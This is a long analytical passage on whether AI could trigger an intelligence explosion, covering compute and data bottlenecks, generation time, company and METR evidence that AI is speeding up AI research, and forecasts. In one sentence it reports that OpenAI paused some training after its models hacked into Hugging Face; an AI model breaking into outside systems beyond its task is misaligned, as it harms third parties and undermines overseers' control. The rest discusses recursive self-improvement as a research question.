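Chan and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold acceleration in about a year and a half assumes that nothing runs short once AI does the research. But the AI would still need computers for its experiments and data for training new models, and each model takes time to train. Some tasks might also need people for much longer than the rest. How much these bottlenecks would matter depends on how far extra thinking can make up for whatever is scarce.

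### A hundred times as much research labour

Suppose AI suddenly gives a company 100 times as much research labour but no more computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally and can replace each other moderately well, economists often model research output as the square root of their product, a formula called Cobb–Douglas, and output rises tenfold. If they are poor replacements for each other, output might instead be 2 / (1/*K* + 1/*L*), where *K* is computing power and *L* is labour, and both start at 1. Raising *L* to 100 then increases output from 1 to only 1.98, and no amount of extra labour could raise it above 2.

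The two formulas differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in the first formula and 0.5 in the second. Adding labour alone can raise output to any level if the elasticity is 1 or more, but only up to a ceiling if it is below 1.

Even the moderate case makes an explosion harder to sustain. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, doubling labour raises output by only 41%, which halves *r* and could easily bring it below 1.

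### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily computing power can replace people in AI research, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If computers can easily replace people, companies should buy much more computing power per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. The companies did so, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would let an explosion continue on a fixed supply of chips.

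Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips were getting cheaper. Companies still shifted their spending from people to computers, which suggests that people could not replace the experiments. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

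The table shows what 100 times the labour would add at different elasticities, if computing power stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity | Source of the figure | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Estimate based on computing power | 35 times as much |
| 1 | Cobb–Douglas formula | 10 times |
| 0.89 | Estimate with a different price for computing power | 7 times |
| 0.5 | Second example above | 2 times |
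| 0 | Estimate based on large experiments, rounded to zero | No change |

The data are too weak to choose between the two main estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, in which 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into experiments and 10% into final training runs, though the two figures may define research differently.

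The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power another way. In their model, any elasticity below 1 rules out an explosion from software alone, unless ideas get easier to find as research advances, which they consider fairly implausible. But at 0.89, with equal weights, the ceiling on research output is about 325 times its starting level. A company could speed up enormously before it neared that limit, so how far the elasticity is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1.

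Which estimate to accept depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the leading models. A company with a third as much computing power for research as for training can't run even one full-sized experiment, but it can run about 333 experiments at a thousandth of the size. More efficient algorithms don't change these numbers by themselves, because they improve experiments and full training runs equally. Researchers can make progress by designing better small experiments if these reliably show what will work at full size, but otherwise they have to wait for more chips.

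Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and might get better at it. If AI researchers learned to draw the same conclusions from experiments a tenth as large, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments, and computing power would limit research less.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

One example that Chan and colleagues cite in support of this reply also shows how it can fail. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used small models to work out how performance improves with size, but their results led developers to train large models on too little data. DeepMind researchers corrected the mistake in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the mistake mattered little at the sizes first tested but more as models grew. They estimate that at the scale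 of 2023 models, correcting it had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase in computing power.

Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that the training of language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent innovations from a small transformer, one at a time and then together. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at that scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so some of the innovations overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested still left the total below a factor of 100.

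Most of the missing progress seems to appear only in larger models. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with size from about eightfold to 29-fold. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the advantage is about 350-fold, even with the flawed advice of 2020. The corrected advice and some smaller improvements bring the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the corrected advice, which both become more valuable as models grow, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

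A seemingly steady flow of new ideas may partly be one old idea becoming more useful as computing power increases. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of newer transformers that send each piece of text through only some of their parts. Compared with LSTMs, these models seem to become 63% more efficient each year, but compared with ordinary transformers, they have stayed twice as efficient. If computing power stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop too. New ideas would also be harder to recognise, because an invention as important as the transformer might look unimpressive in a small experiment.

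These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out training by trial and reward, which has since become important. And a fixed supply of chips could still be large. A company that bought no more chips after 2026 would have far more than anyone had when researchers invented the transformer, and could test new ideas at that scale.

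### How much of the progress came from data

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because some of it came from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares two open language models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Their designs are almost the same, but Qwen3 is far better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to data chosen to teach the skills that people want and test. He says he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same computing power.

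In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small version of this test with designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data was worth a 12-fold increase in computing power, and better designs only a 3.7-fold increase. This does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because the oldest design in the test was GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Patel and Han also warn that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm. They think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

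If this is right, the supply of data could limit the loop. Most of the datasets in the test were better selections from the same archive of web pages, and more careful selection can improve the data only so far. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. This work can't go faster than the experts can write, and Millidge doubts that covering one skill after another would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

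The main reply is that models can produce their own training data wherever a program can check the answers, as they already do in mathematics and coding. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI can change a training program and measure whether the result is better. Ryan Greenblatt made a similar point to Patel and Han, that automated researchers could compare datasets by training models on each. But every comparison uses computing power, so this method partly replaces a shortage of data with a greater need for chips. It would help much less in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

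### How long each round takes

Even with enough chips and data, each round of improvement takes time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth could, in theory, become infinite by a particular date.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, described such a case in 1985. Eleven years later, Yudkowsky made much the same argument about computers whose speed doubles after two years, then one, then half a year. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

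Ord proves that growth in separate rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if the times the rounds take add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. If every round takes at least some minimum time, growth can't reach infinity by any finite date, however large the gains, because only finitely many rounds can finish by then and each adds a finite amount.

The rounds also have to shorten fast enough. Suppose they take a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. A thousand rounds take about seven and a half years and a million take about 14. The total grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite, even though the rounds become as short as we like.

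The table shows what happens to Solomonoff's example if no round can take less than three months.

| Years from the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

With the minimum time per round, speed doubles every three months, or rises 16-fold a year. This is extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth. If each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, the growth rate would keep rising, but speed would still never become infinite.

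Chan and colleagues calculate a tenfold acceleration using an equation that leaves out generation time. At ten times today's pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks. Training runs can now take three months or more, so if all the progress had to come from new three-month runs, each would have to improve efficiency about a hundredfold.

Chan and colleagues suggest two ways around the time that training takes. Developers can keep improving an existing model after its main training, and more efficient training lets them reach a given level sooner. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten training can't also use that gain to train a better model. The quickest loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself, take seconds, but Ord expects the improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens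 each round of improvement, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

Ord's theorem does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because FOOM doesn't require infinite capability. If rounds could be as short as a day, an AI that doubled its ability in each one would improve about a thousandfold in ten days. Even three-month rounds could allow FOOM if a single round could take an AI from human level to far beyond it. But FOOM within days would need either a leap of that size or very short rounds that keep bringing large gains.

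A slower loop could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a decade of progress would still happen every year. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

People could also slow the loop if some of the work still needed them. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would be ten times as fast as before. If people did only 1%, it could be 100 times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, who find that an explosion is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware research. Their result comes from a model, and nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

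A similar limit applies if AI can do every task but improves some parts of the technology much more than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even if the process needed no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Other parts of the technology may be close to their natural limits. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress is likely to come in "growth spurts", with larger gains where results are easy to check. At first, such a spurt could look like an intelligence explosion.

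### More chips and more money

Most of these arguments assume a fixed supply of chips, but the supply is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, 100 times the labour almost doubled research output. With 3.3 times the computing power as well, output would be 6.4 times its starting level. Strong bottlenecks would therefore make the pace of research depend on the supply of chips, but they would not stop research.

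For the acceleration to sustain itself, AI would have to bring about that growth in chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model this possibility as a network in which progress in one technology can speed up progress in others. Suppose that making software 1% better makes software improve 0.8% faster and hardware 0.3% faster, and that making hardware 1% better makes hardware improve 0.8% faster and software 0.3% faster. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.8% is less than the 1% needed to keep its percentage growth from falling. But if both get 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster, so together they accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the general test is whether the combined strength of all these effects (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that lists them) is greater than one.

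More capable AI can also earn more money, which its owners can spend on chips and data to make the next AI more capable. This loop can operate across the whole economy or within one company, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that companies already have such loops. In principle, these loops could sustain an acceleration even if better software alone could not.

Needing more chips would slow an intelligence explosion. New chip factories take years to build, and Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips would take decades. A company that pays for its chips out of revenue has to sell AI that customers find useful. An explosion that depended on this revenue would therefore come after AI had changed much of the economy, as Christiano expects. Investors can shorten the wait by paying for the chips in advance.

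## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The forecasts of a tenfold acceleration start from a time when AI does all AI research. AI does not do all of it yet, but it already does much of the work at the companies that build it, and this seems to have sped up progress at Anthropic, at least. The best outside estimate is that in October 2026 the company was improving its models nearly twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. It is much less certain that this speed-up can keep producing further speed-ups, and most of the evidence comes from companies measuring their own work.

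### What the companies report

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026). In May 2026, Claude, the company's family of AI models, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run code itself. The 80% includes only lines that went into production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. People wrote only some of the remaining code, because other software generated part of it. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code.

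Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes another measure, which Anthropic introduced in September. It records how independently Claude works, using a scale that Epoch AI developed. These are four of the scale's six levels.

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI |
| AL3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 | AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises |
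| AL5 | AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without any human involvement |

Anthropic calls AL4 the level at which Claude "leads". By its count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Most of the work was therefore at AL3, just below AL4, and a slightly different view of what counts as close direction could change the 26% a good deal. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work.

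The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else stayed the same, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise it.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and its staff still set the research priorities. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's AI agents completed successfully. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says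 Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also wrote, in its September post on automating research, that it had paused some training after its models hacked into Hugging Face, a startup, so automating research can also cause delays.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues infer from this that AI has become much more valuable in research. This is reasonable because OpenAI could have used the same chips for experiments, but the increase reflects the gains OpenAI expects and doesn't measure its gains so far.

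### Why more code is not the same as more progress

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality or usefulness.

Engineers also have to review the code, which limits the speedup. Suppose an engineer used to spend four days a week writing code and one day reviewing it. If Claude wrote all the code instantly, the engineer could spend all five days reviewing and get through at most five times as much as before. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. It now has Claude review every proposed change as well, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

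Some of the new code is for work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have paid an engineer to spend that long on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

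Even good, useful code may not speed up research much if other steps limit its pace. If a training run takes a week, a team gains little by writing the program for it in an hour instead of a day. Progress also depends on choosing the right experiments and recognising when an idea has failed, and more code doesn't necessarily help with either.

### How far to trust people's estimates of their own speed

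In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, a view based partly on research by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models.

In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

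The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show how much AI helps developers now. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. The developers in the trial overestimated their speed with AI by about 50%. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold, though there is no particular reason to expect an error of the same size.

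In a METR survey in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and two times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff. The two groups do different work with different models, so both answers could be right. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR again warned that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also criticised the report's overall argument for missing the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it.

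By August, Anthropic had said in its next risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). But the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. This is consistent with the fourfold figure, because people can finish their own tasks several times as fast while the company as a whole speeds up much less. The company still has to wait for computers, reviews and decisions.

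### Tests of AI on research tasks

AI's lead over people is clearer in tests of particular research skills. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to make a program that trains a small AI run as fast as possible without changing what the program does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training.

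In a second test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 points, a method that reached 70 would close half the gap. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

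The agents designed all their own experiments, which makes this better evidence of research ability than the speed test. But people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, the same difficulty that could make computing power a bottleneck.

A third test measured judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

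Cunningham and colleagues include this result in their best evidence for acceleration. It shows improvement from one model to the next, but not that Claude makes better research decisions than people, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models made the better choice only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would make the better choice about 42% of the time.

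AI also still fails at some tasks that experienced researchers can do. GPT-6, for example, cannot solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that people solve in hours or days. So far, AI is generally better than people at improving a score that somebody else has chosen, but worse at finding out why something has gone wrong or deciding what is worth doing.

### An outside measurement

The most direct evidence about the pace of research comes from a report METR published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic let METR's researchers study its internal data and interview its staff between 12 August and 29 October. They saw information about training and computing power, and results from unreleased models.

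According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR used Anthropic's index of test results and found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 times. METR found that growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, but was very unsure of this share.

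If we take both central figures at face value, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's statement in August that its research was not yet going twice as fast, although Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, and METR compared it with an earlier period when AI was already giving some help. The estimate is far below what some employees reported in informal Slack polls in October, when they said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

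METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. Little of the acceleration depends on AI working alone, though there are signs that such work could soon matter more. The finding supports METR's earlier criticism, because the company's pace of progress nearly doubled long before AI could do all the research.

The 1.9 is uncertain for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. And Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid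 Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

The finding also covers only one company. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which compares models from all developers, shows no sign of a doubling. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals or improving fastest on the tests in its own index. It may also have made progress with unreleased models that outsiders could not test. More companies would have to allow this kind of access before we could tell whether AI was speeding up the whole field.

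### How strong the loop would have to be

AI could double the pace of research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, in which each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of the next one. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether this is happening.

They multiply three numbers. The first is the return to research effort, which is the *r* in Jones's equation. The second is how much an increase in AI's capability adds to research effort, and the third is how much an increase in algorithmic efficiency adds to AI's capability. If the product is greater than 1, the loop sustains acceleration.

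For the first number, they assume that efficiency and research effort, which combines people and computing power, both triple every year, so *r* equals 1. For the third, they use Epoch's index and data on how scores rise with training computing power. It is 6.5 on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the computing power adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect.

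The second number therefore has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to it had increased the company's research productivity by 15%.

Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit then, which fits METR's trial. They also assume that by 2026 it made engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff said. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken an almost twelvefold gain.

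This is a rough calculation, and several of its assumptions could easily be wrong. The table shows how the result changes when we vary one assumption at a time. Only the first row is from the paper, and we calculated the others with the same formula.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain achieved per point |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
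| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Staff account for only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The fourfold gain all came in the last nine points | 15% | 15% |

The second row uses a recent estimate that covers every stage of AI development, including later stages of training. With that figure, the loop would already be strong enough. The third row uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the first stage of training in the largest models, which makes the condition harder to meet. The fivefold growth in the fourth row is only an illustration, but research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently because companies now use so much computing power to run coding models.

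The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Research effort also increases less than staff speed, because companies need chips to run experiments. Both corrections make the loop less likely to sustain itself. The data are also slightly mismatched, since the staff survey was about Mythos Preview while the 16 points lead up to Opus 4.8.

The last row shows the main reason to think the threshold may be close. An average over 16 points hides any change along the way, and the most recent improvements have probably helped research much more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching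 the threshold.

That conclusion seems right, but the margin is too small and uncertain to be reassuring. Even so, passing the threshold would not by itself mean FOOM had begun. Companies could greatly improve the estimate by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a randomized trial to measure how much researchers gain from a slightly better model.

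### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might leave most of the economy largely unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs only "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, and not the "broad" ones on which the economy depends. If AI gets better at improving algorithms, and better algorithms make it better still at that task, efficiency can accelerate even if AI gets no better at running a business or caring for patients.

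The outcome depends on how much each gain in efficiency adds to broad capabilities. Suppose that making AI 1% more efficient makes efficiency improve 1.2% faster. Because 1.2 is greater than 1, the percentage growth of efficiency keeps rising. But suppose each 1% gain in efficiency also weakens the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The figure for broad capabilities is then 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9. Because 0.9 is less than 1, their growth slows even while efficiency accelerates.

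This weakening is plausible because success is harder to check in much ordinary work, and AI may also run short of good data on such work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mainly in software, mathematics, games and other areas where results are easy to check. We might see famous mathematical problems solved while messier work changes very little.

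The line between the two is not sharp. Software is narrow by this definition, but it is also a large industry. Narrow progress could also have broader effects. For example, an AI trying only to improve its test scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to update its weights while people are using it. Either discovery would help with almost every kind of work.

The distinction also matters for Yudkowsky's argument, because an AI that was superhuman only at speeding up training programs would, like Deep Blue, fall short of his definition of intelligence. For FOOM to follow, the narrow progress would have to spread quickly to other abilities. METR's measurement can't show whether this has started at Anthropic, because most of the tests it used are narrow.

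### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of acceleration vary widely, partly because they are about different events. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study on the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The study asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, so that three years' growth would fit into one. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster said 8%.

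In May 2026 Clark, who helped to found Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. That is a much bolder prediction than the METR panel's, but the two are closer than the percentages suggest. Clark was forecasting what AI will be able to do, while the panel was asked how fast progress would be. A company could have the AI that Clark describes but too few chips to triple its pace, or it could triple its pace using very good assistants that never work alone.

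The panel also answered before most of the evidence described here existed. METR has since found that one company's progress nearly doubled within a year. The panel was asked about a different measure and a larger change, a tripling in the growth of effective compute, but METR's finding still makes 8% look rather low.

Other forecasts extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI can do. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. By this measure, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks two years later. The length has recently been doubling about every four months. Anthropic calculates that in 2027 AI could be doing tasks that take a person weeks. If the trend continued until mid-2028, the length would double about seven more times, to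 roughly nine months of full-time work. Chan and colleagues also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by then.

The trend has been fairly regular, but METR's tasks are already too short to measure the best models accurately. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours. A model that succeeded at half of its months-long projects would still leave people with a lot of checking to do, and those projects usually have less clear goals than ones that take a day.

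Anthropic thinks AI development will most likely become largely automated, while people continue to choose the directions and judge the results. It thinks AI could go on to build its own successors, but that this is not inevitable. Governments may also influence what happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". In the United States, local opposition has already slowed the supply of computing power, leading developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

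## What deployed systems have changed so far

We can now partly check the claim made by people who doubted FOOM in 2023 but expected a lot from GPT-4. By December 2026, people had been using GPT-4 and its successors for almost four years without an intelligence explosion. These systems have spread very quickly and changed how programmers work, but most firms still report no effect on their productivity or employment, and the world economy is growing at about its usual pace.

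### How many people use AI, and how much

ChatGPT has grown from 100 million weekly users to 1.2 billion in about three years. The figures in the table are OpenAI's own, as reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
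| October 2025 | 800 million |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The number of ChatGPT users doubled three times in the two years to October 2025, then grew by half over the following year. OpenAI still put it at more than 1.2 billion on 2 December 2026. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), more than 100 million of them pay, or about one in twelve.

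The number of weekly users is a weak measure of AI's effects, because someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who works with ChatGPT all day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", AI agents that act without waiting for a prompt. A dot can monitor its user's email and calendar for changes and browse the web on its own cloud computer. In the United States it can also pay for purchases if the user confirms each one. AutoGPT, a similar attempt from 2023 that used GPT-4, rarely finished anything substantial. OpenAI now includes dots in its $20-a-month plan, but that doesn't show how reliably they work.

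Many firms also use AI, but often not very much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI let them work twice as fast during that time, it would save them 1.5 hours, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week.

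### What customers pay

Revenue is better evidence than user numbers, because customers rarely keep paying for something they find useless. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. These figures come from the prospectus for its November stock market listing. Auditors check the yearly figures in a prospectus, but usually not the quarterly ones.

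Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion. Lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter growth, so customers' use of AI grew faster than their spending.

OpenAI has not gone public, so its figures are harder to check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on an unnamed source for the figure in its title, though OpenAI's finance chief has since given the same figure. News reports often use a run rate instead, which projects recent sales over a full year. Run rates are unaudited and can differ widely. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, also from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. But OpenAI told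 investors in November that its run rate had been about $50 billion at the end of September, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

OpenAI took in $10 billion over the whole quarter, which gives us a way to check both figures. If the run rate is one month's sales multiplied by twelve, $50 billion means about $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion in July and August. A run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September and an average of only $2.1 billion in the two months before. That is hard to believe, unless the higher figure includes sales that OpenAI had agreed but not yet counted as revenue.

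Together the two companies took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, a little under a tenth of 1% of world output. The total is rough because they calculate revenue differently. OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, so investors are paying for part of what its customers get.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, and that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950. It would be surprising if so many firms were getting nothing for their money, but their spending doesn't show how much they gain, since a firm might buy AI mainly because it fears falling behind.

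### More code, but only a little more software

The best evidence on what AI adds to output comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They looked at three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, the second generation writes and edits code alongside the developer, and the newest takes a task and works on it alone.

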